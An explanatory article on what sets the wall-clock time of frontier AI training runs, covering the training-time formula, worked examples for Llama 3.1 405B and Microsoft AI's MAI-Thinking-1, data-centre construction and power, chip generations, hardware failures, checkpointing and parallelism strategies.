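# How long frontier AI training and deployment take, and what sets the pace

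## The stages from cluster to deployed model, and the arithmetic of training time

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models in existence when it appears. To make one, a company connects thousands of specialised chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), and runs them for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights. Wall-clock time, the number of calendar days this takes, determines how soon one model can follow another and how long everyone else has to prepare for what the new one can do. Accounts of the effort tend to focus instead on money or on the amount of computation, which is counted in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip).

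### From an empty hall to a public release

The process starts with a cluster, a set of networked chips that can all work on one job. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model of the same name, gives an unusually full account of what follows. Microsoft AI trained the model on about 8,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips at one site. It sized the cluster by working backwards from the model it planned, the amount of text it wanted to use and the efficiency it had seen in earlier runs.

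While builders install the chips, other staff can prepare the data. Microsoft AI gathered 30 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from web pages, code, books and academic papers, and processed all of them in-house.

In the meantime, researchers can also run small experiments on older or smaller machines to settle the design before committing the big cluster to it. Before training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, Meta trained a series of much smaller models, the largest with 16 billion parameters. From these, its researchers extrapolated that the best size for the computation available was 402 billion parameters, and they built a model with 405 billion (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The biggest of these experiments used about 1/3,800 of the computation of the final run. But developers run many such experiments, which together cost more than the final run.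 In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on computation in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, over roughly the following year. The rest went on experiments, generating synthetic data and models that were never released.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the entire data set. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. In RL, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

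Testing runs alongside and after this. Microsoft AI had people attack the model throughout development to find unsafe behaviour, and added some of what they found to the training data. Staff may then use a finished model internally before customers do. According to a Chinese press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic disclosed three unreleased models in early December 2026, dated August, September and November, and confirmed that the one with the best pretraining result was the strongest it had in internal use. Release comes last. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement.

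Much of the work in these stages overlaps. Microsoft AI ran three RL efforts in parallel from the same starting model, one for science and mathematics, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then merged the results into a single model and finished with a short extra round of RL. It also started RL before the final pretrained model was ready. When a newer base model became available, the team trained it on around a million successful attempts from the earlier RL run and continued from there.

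The total time is set by the critical path, the chain of steps that cannot overlap. For a developer with its data and design ready, the path consists of finishing the cluster, pretraining, the last of the RL, final tests and release. If the data are late, data preparation is also on the path. Halving the time of a stage off the path saves no days overall, so a faster method or a bigger cluster can be real progress and still not change the release date.

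### The training-time identity

For pretraining, usually the biggest single block of computing on the path, the length follows from simple arithmetic:

days = FLOP needed / (number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × goodput × 86,400)

The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The standard estimate of the FLOP needed, which appears in *ÜberWeb* (2026), is 6 × parameters × tokens. Processing each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and working out how the parameters should change takes four more. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so for these models the estimate includes only the active parameters.

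Rated speed is the manufacturer's maximum for the chip, and it depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. NVIDIA rates its H100, the main training chip of 2024, at 989 teraFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 with 8-bit ones. Utilisation is the share of rated speed that goes into useful training arithmetic while the job runs. It is below 100% because chips also spend time waiting for data and for each other. A utilisation figure is hard to interpret without knowing which rating it uses. Goodput is the share of elapsed time in which the job makes progress that the developer keeps, so it excludes time lost to failures and restarts.

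A 2021 version of this formula, which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reproduces, has an 8 where the modern estimate has a 6, because training software then commonly repeated part of the calculation to save memory. A shortcut is to divide the number of tokens by the measured training speed. Meta trained its original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model (2023) on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 2,048 chips that each processed about 380 tokens a second, which works out to about 21 days.

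Llama 3.1 405B is the best large model for a full worked example, because Meta published nearly all the inputs to the identity. The model is two years old, and its successors run on faster chips. Its training run needed 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 16,384 H100s at 989 teraFLOP per second each and 40% utilisation, the cluster did about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. At that rate, the run would take 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days, before interruptions.

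The inputs largely agree with *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Multiplying six by 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta measured 400 teraFLOP per second per chip and reported this as 41% utilisation. Using NVIDIA's rating, it is closer to 40%, presumably because of rounding, but the difference changes the training time by less than two days. Meta also reported that more than 90% of the time went to useful training, so interruptions would stretch 68 days to 75 at most.

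The number of chips is the least certain input. Meta used only 8,192 chips for one stage of pretraining, at 430 teraFLOP per second each. The entire run would have taken 125 days on that many chips, so 68 days is a minimum. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the run at around two months, which suggests that the stage on fewer chips was short.

The same sum works for Microsoft AI's much more recent run.

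| | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | MAI-Thinking-1's base model (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 35 billion |
| Tokens | 15.6 trillion | 30 trillion |
| FLOP needed | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chips | 16,384 H100 | 8,192 GB200 |
| Rated speed, 16-bit (teraFLOP/s) | 989 | 2,500 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 20% |
| Days before interruptions | 68 | 18 |
| Goodput | 90% | 90% |
| Days with interruptions | 75 | 20 |

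The overhead of Microsoft AI's run gives a second estimate of its length. Microsoft AI put the total overhead at 51 hours. Goodput was 90%, so the overhead was a tenth of the run, and the run took 510 hours, or 21 days. The two estimates differ by a day, which is decent evidence that the identity works. Part of the gap probably comes from the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, which leaves out some arithmetic that Microsoft AI counts in its utilisation.

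Because the factors in the denominator are multiplied together, a gain in any one of them shortens the run in proportion. When Microsoft AI changed its design and doubled the cluster from 4,096 to 8,192 chips, utilisation dropped to about 16%, and engineers brought it back up to 20%. That improvement alone shortens a run by a fifth, for example from 25 days to 20, with no new hardware.

The identity works less well for RL. Much of RL is spent generating rollouts, which keeps chips far less busy than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and at most 20% for RL.

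### What more chips cannot shorten

The identity leaves out the fact that pretraining steps must run one after another. In each step, the cluster processes one batch of data, works out how the weights should change, and updates them. The next step starts from the new weights, so it can't begin early. Meta's batches grew from 4 million tokens to 16 million over the run, which works out at about 1.15 million steps, or one every five seconds for 68 days. Extra chips can shorten the run by making each step faster, but only up to a limit that depends on the batch size and the network.

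Adding chips doesn't shorten some other parts of the path. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of training after pretraining, and in each round people compared answers from the latest models to produce new data for the next. Microsoft AI went through five major generations of its design. In each generation, it tested every change against the current baseline, then made the accepted changes part of the new baseline. A larger cluster lets a team try more ideas in each generation, but the team still has to see the results of one generation before it can plan the next. Developers may also choose to wait. 机器之心 reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

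Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, puts a number on this. If a share *s* of the original time has to stay sequential and the rest becomes *k* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 70 are computing that more chips can shorten and 30 are annotation, review and final tests. If the computing runs twice as fast, the project takes 65 days. If it runs ten times as fast, the project takes 37 days, an overall speed-up of 2.7 times. With unlimited chips, it still takes 30 days. Past a certain point, a developer can save more time by shortening those 30 days than by buying more chips.

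Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs every month, each the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Lee counted runs going on in parallel, so dividing 30 days by 23 doesn't give the length of a single run. One run would take a little over a day only if all the chips could work on it together efficiently, which the calculation doesn't establish.

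### How long frontier runs last

There is little public information about training runs for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The Microsoft AI run is the best documented. It took about three weeks and used only a sixth of the computation Meta used in 2024. Even the familiar figure for GPT-4, 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips, comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis's analysis of leaked data, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

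Labs disclosed more at the end of 2026. In November OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5 (loss measures how badly a model predicts text). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed this as rare openness from a closed lab. Anthropic published its own losses in December. But readers can't work out how many days a run took from a loss and a date. They can't work it out from the dates of successive models either, since a company with several clusters can have several runs going at once.

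Anthropic's other disclosure is more useful. According to 机器之心, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often much less, and that outsiders tend to overestimate the figure. A ceiling on FLOP limits the number of chips multiplied by the number of days, but not the number of days alone. At Meta's utilisation and goodput, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 33 days on 100,000 H100s and 163 days on 20,000. Total FLOP doesn't determine the length of the largest publicly known run either, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed in September 2026 at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

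The remaining option is to estimate training time from trends. Epoch AI studied 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by computation at release, and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Its trend line reaches 8.6 months in May 2027. Working back from there gives a typical frontier run of a little over four months in mid-2025 and about six in mid-2026.

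Those numbers are probably too high for the most capable models. Epoch AI selected its sample by training computation, and if McCandlish is right, the leading models in 2026 were not especially large by that measure. Epoch AI has also observed that training runs rarely exceed six months, because the hardware and methods behind them go out of date. A range of a few weeks to six months fits all the public evidence. A narrower estimate for a particular closed model requires guessing the number of chips, the utilisation, or both.

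### Where the growth in training compute came from

The identity can also be used to break down the growth in training compute. Rearranged, it gives the computation in a run as the number of chips times their speed times the length of the run, adjusted for utilisation and goodput. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for the largest models since 2018, a period in which total training compute grew about 4.2 times a year.

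| Source of growth | Growth per year (10th–90th percentile) | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× (1.50–1.91) | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× (1.37–1.71) | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× (1.36–1.48) | 27% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6 rather than 4.2 because the data for each come from somewhat different sets of models. Utilisation may also have risen slightly, perhaps by 1.1 times a year, but only 22 models had figures for it and Epoch AI left it out of the shares. The order of the three is fairly robust. When Epoch AI looked at only the five largest models at each date instead of the ten largest, the share from more chips rose to 48%.

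Epoch AI compares the original Transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, with Llama 3.1 405B. The Transformer trained on 8 GPUs for 12 hours, and Llama on about 16,000 GPUs for two months. Llama used about 2,000 times as many chips, each of them faster, for about 120 times as long.

Of the trends in the table, only longer runs add to training time. If the number and speed of chips in a cluster kept growing at the table's rates, a run of fixed size would take about 2.4 times fewer days each year, provided the extra chips could all work on it efficiently. The 68 days that Llama 3.1 405B took in 2024 would fall to 12 by 2026. For most of this period, developers of the largest models instead put the whole gain into bigger runs, and also let the runs go on for longer. If run length stops growing while the other two trends continue, training compute would grow roughly 2.5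 times a year.

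## Building a cluster and keeping it running

The training-time identity takes the number of working chips as given. Getting those chips into one place with enough electricity and cooling takes much longer than most training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the time from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt (GW) of total power, roughly what a million US homes use, at 1 to 3.6 years across large American sites. A developer that wants a much bigger cluster for next year's model therefore needs one that is already under construction. Once the cluster is running, hardware faults interrupt the work, often many times a day, and each interruption lengthens the run slightly.

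### From an empty site to a working cluster

A company can save time by starting from a site that already has power. Meta trains its frontier models on Prometheus, a cluster in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus*, by Meta engineers Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), says the site was a conventional data centre handling web traffic two years ago. For an earlier cluster of 129,000 H100s, Meta emptied five working data centres. Converge Digest reported that the company moved their workloads elsewhere, dug trenches for new fibre and designed robots to move the racks, to get enough power and cooling in one place.

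A new site needs a grid connection, its own generators, or both. In September, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported that SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, was building a 1.2 GW power plant to bring its chips fully online. Meta has used jet engines to generate electricity.

The building itself can go up quickly. Meta houses some of its servers in tents, which take three months to build (Morales, 2026, *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers*). Its Prometheus cluster combines tents with traditional data centres and buildings designed for AI.

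After the roof is on, workers have to fit out the interior, then install and connect the racks of chips. Epoch AI allows 150 days for this when it estimates opening dates. If a building still has no visible power or cooling equipment by then, Epoch pushes the date back until there is evidence of both. The 150 days is an assumption about a typical building, so a well-prepared company may finish sooner.

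Much of the fitting out is networking. At Prometheus, 72 GB200 chips in a pair of racks share links fast enough for them to act as a single accelerator. More cables connect these groups across each building and then connect the buildings to each other. Another layer can connect data centres in different regions, according to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026). Staff also have to test the machines and replace any that don't work before a large job can start.

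Putting up a tent takes three months and fitting it out takes five, so a site can be running in eight months if the power and chips arrive on time. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newest large site, took about that long. Epoch AI first recorded it on 28 February 2025, when it had no computing power, and listed it as running the equivalent of 280,000 H100s by 19 October, just under eight months later.

Large sites open in stages, so the first chips can be running long before the last ones arrive. The table uses Epoch AI's records to show how quickly five sites grew after opening. It gives their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak speed of one H100.

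| Site | First computing power recorded | Later computing power | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 25,000 in August 2024 | 200,000 in February 2025 | 6 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 in June 2025 | 690,000 in March 2026 | 9 |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 130,000 in September 2025 | 510,000 in May 2026 | 8 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 92,000 in October 2025 | 760,000 in May 2026 | 7 |
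| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 280,000 in October 2025 | 560,000 in April 2026 | 6 |

Clusters can grow much faster over short periods. Colossus 1 went from 25,000 to 100,000 chips in three weeks in the summer of 2024. Installing chips evidently takes little time once the building, power and chips are ready.

Opening a cluster in stages also lets a developer start training before construction is finished. Meta trained Muse Wonder, its current frontier model, on the first phase of Prometheus while it continued to build the rest. Epoch AI recorded the first chips there in October 2025, and Meta had trained and released the model by October 2026. The remaining construction will affect the timing of a later model.

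All these figures are estimates. Epoch AI often estimates a site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The size of a site is only an upper limit on the size of a training run there, because companies may share the site. Colossus 2, for example, serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

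### Power is usually the slowest step

Construction schedules tend to slip by a few months. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach 1 GW of total power in January 2026 and Colossus 2 to do so in February. Total power includes cooling and other overheads, which Epoch AI assumes add 20% to the power of the computing equipment at Amazon's sites and 40% at most others. By that measure, Epoch AI's later records put New Carlisle at about 750 megawatts (MW) in early February and 1,090 MW in late March, so it reached 1 GW up to two months late. Colossus 2 reached 1 GW between early April and mid-June, two to four months late. That was 13 to 15 months after the first record of the site, compared with the 12 months xAI had projected.

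Projects further from completion have slipped more. Epoch AI originally forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be fully operational by September 2027, but now forecasts the second quarter of 2028.

For large American sites in 2026, the slowest step is probably getting enough electricity. Epoch AI's construction milestones don't include a separate date for the grid connection, so they don't show how many months each site waited for power. To avoid the wait, Meta emptied working data centres and runs servers on jet engines, and SpaceXAI is building a power plant big enough for a city. Companies would be unlikely to take such steps if they could get grid power within a few weeks.

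An expensive generator can pay for itself even if it only runs until the grid connection is ready, because leaving chips idle costs so much. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server capacity costs about $44 billion, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. If that hardware has a useful life of five years, leaving it switched off for a month wastes around $500 million.

Cancelled and delayed projects provide weaker evidence. SynMax, a construction data company, counted nearly 600 data-centre projects, totalling over 30 GW, that were due to come online in 2026. It now expects about 200, totalling about 10 GW. But a project can also fail because it has no customer or no permit, so the missing 20 GW can't all be attributed to power shortages. Money seems to be less of a problem for the largest developers. Epoch AI's August 2026 case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely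 to be the immediate obstacle to more computing.

Chip supply can also be the limit, especially in China. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips and has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But it already had about 16% as much electrical power for its computers in February 2026, so each megawatt supports less than half as much computing as at Colossus 2, and more electricity alone wouldn't close the gap. Even for American companies, the newest chips arrive in limited numbers at first. In October 2026 Meta was still waiting for the first Vera Rubin chips, NVIDIA's successor to the GB200 generation, to reach Prometheus.

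### What a new generation of chips does to training time

NVIDIA rates the GB200 at about 2.5 times the speed of the H100 for 16-bit arithmetic. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the rated speed, because a chip can fit more multiplications into the same area and has less data to move. The H100 can use as few as 8 bits, with a rated speed of 1,979 teraFLOP per second, while the GB200 can use 4 bits, with a rated speed of 10,000. NVIDIA announced Vera Rubin in January 2026 with a 4-bit training speed of 35,000 teraFLOP per second, 3.5 times the GB200's.

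Rated chip speed has risen almost 18-fold over two generations if each chip uses its fastest number format, but developers don't get all of that gain. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so software has to rescale the numbers constantly to keep rounding errors small, and it usually leaves the most sensitive parts of the calculation at higher precision. Amdahl's law applies here too. If the work that takes up a fifth of each training step stays at 16 bits and the rest runs four times as fast, the whole step runs only 2.5 times as fast.

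Newer chips still greatly shorten a run of fixed size. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 68 days on 16,384 H100s and would take 27 days on the same number of GB200s, at the same precision and utilisation. A run that takes 28 days on GB200s with 4-bit numbers could in principle take 8 days on Vera Rubin chips.

Low utilisation can cancel part of the gain from newer chips. Microsoft AI reached 20% utilisation on its GB200s, half of what Meta got from its H100s in 2024. Microsoft's model was a mixture of experts, which is harder to run efficiently, so the chips explain only part of the gap. But at 20% the Llama run would take 54 days on GB200s, which would remove most of the benefit of the new generation.

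Comparing equal numbers of chips also overstates the advantage of newer ones, because they use more electricity. At a site with a fixed power supply, the relevant measure is computing power per megawatt. Epoch AI's records imply about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt for Colossus 1 in early 2025 and 1,210 for Prometheus in January 2026, or 1.7 times as many. At 40% utilisation and with 100 MW for its computers, a site like Colossus 1 could do the Llama run in 15 days and one like Prometheus in 9. Both figures assume that all the chips can work efficiently on a single job.

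The largest clusters have grown more through added electrical power than through better chips. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months. Computing power has therefore grown 3.3 times a year and electrical power 2.3 times. Better chips account for the remaining factor of 1.4 a year, which agrees with the figure of roughly 40% a year for energy efficiency in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

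Extra power therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the largest sites stopped getting more electricity and only replaced their chips, their computing power would double about every 23 months. Faster chips would still shorten training runs, but much more slowly than one might expect from the last two years. Developers would also have more reason to wait for the next generation of chips, because those chips would be better value.

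### Why one faulty host can stall a whole job

A host is a server with a few chips in it. In each pretraining step, thousands of hosts share the work and combine their results, and none can start the next step until all have finished. If one crashes, all the others sit idle.

To recover from a failure, the software has to notice it, stop the job and replace the broken host with a working one. It then loads a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and everything else the job needs to continue, onto all the chips. Finally, the cluster repeats any training steps completed since that checkpoint.

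A slow host can be worse than a broken one because it is harder to spot. Llama 3.1 405B's 68 days of training would have become 82 if one host had taken six seconds to do its share of each five-second step and nobody had removed it. In a 2024 account of how it maintains its clusters, Meta called hosts that are slightly slow or have minor faults "extremely damaging" for jobs of this kind.

Meta's engineers published unusually good figures for Muse Wonder in October 2026. Goodput was above 85% in pretraining and above 90% in RL. These runs averaged about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the average to more than 54,000.

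A single chip would run for more than five years before it reached 47,000 hours. A large cluster gets there in minutes:

time between interruptions = GPU-hours between interruptions / number of chips

A job running on 100,000 chips would be interrupted once every 28 minutes, or once every 32 minutes at the improved rate of one interruption per 54,000 GPU-hours. Prometheus will eventually have about a million chips. If they all worked on one job at the improved rate, it would be interrupted roughly every three minutes.

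In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Hoffman and Smith (2026) use an illustrative failure rate of 0.01%, which they say guarantees a failure every day on more than 10,000 chips. If that rate is per chip per day, Meta's is about five times higher, at 0.05%, which means five interruptions a day on 10,000 chips.

Chips have not become much more reliable since 2024. Meta had 419 unexpected failures during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*. That is about one failure every three hours, or one per 50,700 GPU-hours, which is slightly better than the first figure for Muse Wonder and slightly worse than the second. About half of the failures came from the GPUs or their memory.

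The two sets of figures may not count the same things. The 419 failures exclude 47 planned interruptions that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also lists. Including them lowers the Llama figure to 45,600 GPU-hours. The Muse Wonder figure is an overall average for pretraining and RL, and Meta's engineers don't specify whether it includes planned stops, but the difference is small either way.

Chips now do more work between interruptions. A GB200 can do 2.5 times as much work per hour as an H100, so a run of fixed size needs fewer GPU-hours and has fewer interruptions. The whole Llama run would have about 530 interruptions at the 2024 rate, compared with about 225 on GB200s with the same utilisation and 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions.

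Using more chips doesn't reduce the number of interruptions. A run on twice as many chips takes half as long but uses the same number of GPU-hours, so it has the same number of interruptions on average, and each one stops twice as many chips. If recovery takes five minutes, 225 interruptions add 19 hours to the run, however long it would otherwise last. That adds about 3% to a month-long run and 11% to a week-long one.

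Interruptions have so far had a moderate effect on frontier runs. Raising goodput from 85% to 90% would cut a 60-day run to about 57 days, which is far less than a new generation of chips can save. But keeping goodput that high gets harder as clusters grow. If a cluster is interrupted every 28 minutes, a goodput of 85% allows it to lose an average of just over four minutes per interruption, including the time to detect the problem, recover and redo lost work.

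### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving more often means less work to repeat after a failure, but training may have to pause for each save. There is a standard formula for the best compromise:

interval = √(2 × save time × mean time between failures)

The share of time a training job spends saving its progress is about the time each save takes divided by the interval between saves. If each save takes 10 seconds, a job that saves every 100 seconds spends about 10% of its time saving, while one that saves every 1,000 seconds spends about 1%.

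The cost of repeated work goes the other way. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys half an interval of work. The share of time lost this way is half the interval divided by the mean time between failures. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which gives the formula for the interval. Adding them up at that point gives the total loss:

share of time lost ≈ √(2 × save time / mean time between failures)

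If a save takes 10 seconds and failures are 28 minutes apart, the job should save about every three minutes, and it loses about 11% of its time. The next table applies the formula to clusters of different sizes, assuming one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours.

| Chips in the job | Time between interruptions | Best interval with a 10-second save | Time lost with a 10-second save | Time lost with a 1-second save |
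|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2.9 hours | 7.6 minutes | 4% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 28 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 11% | 3% |
| 500,000 | 5.6 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 24% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 minutes | 1 minute | 34% | 11% |

The formula assumes that saving takes much less time than the gap between failures, so the 10-second figures in the last two rows are rough. Because of the square root, using ten times as many chips roughly triples the share of time lost. Cutting the save time to a tenth cancels that increase exactly.

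Save time here means only the time that training is paused. Software can shorten the pause by quickly copying the weights to the host's ordinary memory, then writing them to permanent storage after training resumes. A job can then save often without losing much time, provided it has enough memory and network capacity to finish each save before starting the next.

Better hardware reduces the loss only modestly. When Meta went from 47,000 to 54,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, interruptions for a given amount of work fell by 13%. On 100,000 chips with a 10-second save, the same improvement would lower the loss in the formula from 10.9% to 10.1%.

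The formula also leaves out the time needed to restart the job. If detecting the problem, replacing the host and loading the checkpoint together take five minutes, a job interrupted every 28 minutes loses another 18% of its time, more than the 11% it loses to saving and repeated work. On a big cluster, a developer may therefore gain more from faster restarts than from better checkpoints.

### Spare chips and failed replicas

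The simplest way to restart faster is to keep spare hosts switched on and tested. When a host fails, the software replaces it with a spare and resumes training from the last checkpoint, and technicians can repair the broken host later. In 2024, Meta held back some capacity for failures and maintenance, and its software automatically stopped planned maintenance when this reserve ran out.

The number of spare chips a cluster needs depends on how long repairs take and how much equipment each fault takes out of service. A job on 100,000 chips with an interruption every 28 minutes has about 51 interruptions a day. If each one takes a four-chip host out of service for two days, about 100 hosts are under repair at any time, and replacing them requires about 400 spare chips, or 0.4% of the cluster. If technicians have to take a whole group of 72 linked chips out of service for each fault, the reserve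 rises to more than 7%. Both figures are on the high side because many faults clear after a restart.

Spares don't solve the main problem, which is that one failure still stops the whole job. A more ambitious method uses the fact that a large job usually runs many complete copies of the model, called replicas, each spread over its own set of chips. Each replica processes a different part of the batch, and the replicas average their results at the end of the step. If a chip fails, the software can drop its replica and let the others continue with a slightly smaller batch. Once the chip is repaired or replaced, the replica copies the current weights from a healthy one and rejoins. No replica has to load an old checkpoint, and the healthy ones don't repeat completed steps.

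A job can lose far less time if only the failed replica stops. Suppose 100,000 chips are divided into 100 replicas of 1,000 chips each, and a failed replica takes ten minutes to return. If the entire job stopped for those ten minutes after each failure, it would lose about 36% of its time. If only the failed replica stopped, the loss would be 0.4%, or about 1% if the other 99 also paused for ten seconds to reorganise.

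Continuing without a failed replica only works well if there are many replicas. A very large model may need so many chips per replica that the cluster has room for only a few. With four replicas of 25,000 chips, losing one for ten minutes out of every 28 loses 9% of the cluster's computing time, not counting any pauses. The software also has to add and remove thousands of chips from a running job without errors. The batch size changes whenever a replica drops out, which makes it harder for engineers to diagnose problems by reproducing a run exactly. Developers still need checkpoints for faults that affect every replica at once, such as a power cut or a bug that corrupts the weights.

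Failures can be less disruptive in RL than in pretraining because the chips that generate rollouts can often work independently for a while. A failure may interrupt a few unfinished attempts without stopping the whole cluster. This may be why Muse Wonder had higher goodput in RL than in pretraining, although Meta's engineers give no breakdown.

### Fixing the cause of the failures

Maintenance can also reduce failures, but developers have to do it while the cluster is in use. Meta's 2024 account lists more than 30 types of maintenance operation and 50 components that need updates. Some low-level updates take hours to install or require a reboot. Meta therefore takes a small group of servers out of service, applies all the updates that are due, puts the group back and moves on to the next. Larger groups interrupt training less often but leave more chips idle during each round.

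Even a simple fix can be slow to take effect. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a firmware update rolled out across a large fleet of machines. After six days, automatic safety checks halted the update because too many hosts had failed to reboot properly. Those hosts had been stuck before the update reached them. The engineers changed the check to ignore machines that were already unhealthy, and the update finished nine days later.

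Rolling out the fix to every machine took 15 days. Microsoft AI's pretraining run lasted about three weeks, so a fix that started rolling out at that pace on the first day of a run that long would reach the last machines with less than a week left.

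## How many chips can work on one training run

A developer with a large, reliable cluster still has to divide one model and one stream of text among thousands of chips. Adding chips shortens a run only while each chip has enough arithmetic to do between exchanges of data with the others. Llama 3.1 405B needed 68 days of computing on 16,384 H100s. Based on one published model of these limits, the run could probably have used about 250,000 H100s before communication wasted much of their time, and would have taken four or five days.

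### Four ways to divide the work

Data parallelism splits the batch among replicas of the model. At the end of each step, the replicas average their gradients, which list how much each weight should change to reduce the loss. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate that each replica must receive about two numbers per parameter per step.

For Llama, that comes to 810 billion numbers. Meta spread each replica over 128 chips, so each chip received about 6.3 billion. At two to four bytes per number, the exchange takes a quarter to half a second over the cluster's 400-gigabit-per-second links. A full-size step took six seconds, and chips can do much of the exchange while still calculating. But the amount of data per replica doesn't fall when more replicas join. If extra replicas cut the step to one second, the exchange would take a quarter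 to half as long as the step itself.

Tensor parallelism splits the model's weight matrices so that several chips share each multiplication. Each chip gets only a partial result, so the chips have to combine their results after every one or two multiplications. Meta kept tensor parallelism within servers of eight chips, which have much faster links to each other than to the rest of the cluster. Once many chips share each multiplication, quadrupling their number reduces each chip's arithmetic to a quarter but its traffic only to half, so communication eventually takes longer than the arithmetic.

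Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips. Llama has 126 layers, as *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists, and Meta divided them among 16 stages. Each stage passes its output to the next, which needs little bandwidth but leaves chips idle while they wait for work to reach them. To reduce the waiting, developers cut the batch into pieces and feed them in one after another:

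idle share = (stages − 1) / (stages − 1 + pieces)

On the full cluster, each Llama replica processed 16 sequences of text per step. Feeding these one at a time through 16 stages would leave the chips idle 48% of the time. Meta reduced the idle time by giving each stage several separate slices of the model, so that work reached every stage sooner. With eight slices per stage, the chips would be idle about 10% of the time. Utilisation still fell from 43% to 41% when Meta doubled the cluster from 8,192 chips to 16,384, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes to each replica getting half as many sequences.

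Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. It puts different experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs. It can't split the work into more parts than there are experts, and the other chips have to wait for a chip with a popular expert to finish. With many experts, each also processes fewer tokens at once, which makes the arithmetic less efficient.

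Large runs combine these methods. Meta used 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism, for a total of 16,384 chips (8 × 16 × 128). For very long documents, it also split each sequence among 16 groups of chips and cut the number of replicas to eight. Combining methods limits communication because each method's traffic grows with the number of ways it splits the work, while the number of chips is the product of those splits. For a dense model (one without experts) and a fixed batch, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that using 16 times as many chips calls for roughly four times as much tensor parallelism and twice as much each of data and pipeline parallelism.

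### Why the number of steps sets a floor

However a developer divides the work, training steps have to happen one after another. That gives a lower limit on training time:

training time ≥ (tokens / batch size) × shortest time per step

Llama's 15.6 trillion training tokens would fill 975,000 batches of 16 million tokens. With one step per batch, a 68-day run would average one step every six seconds. At one second per step, it would take 11 days. The real run had about 1.15 million steps because Meta used smaller batches for the first 2.87 trillion tokens.

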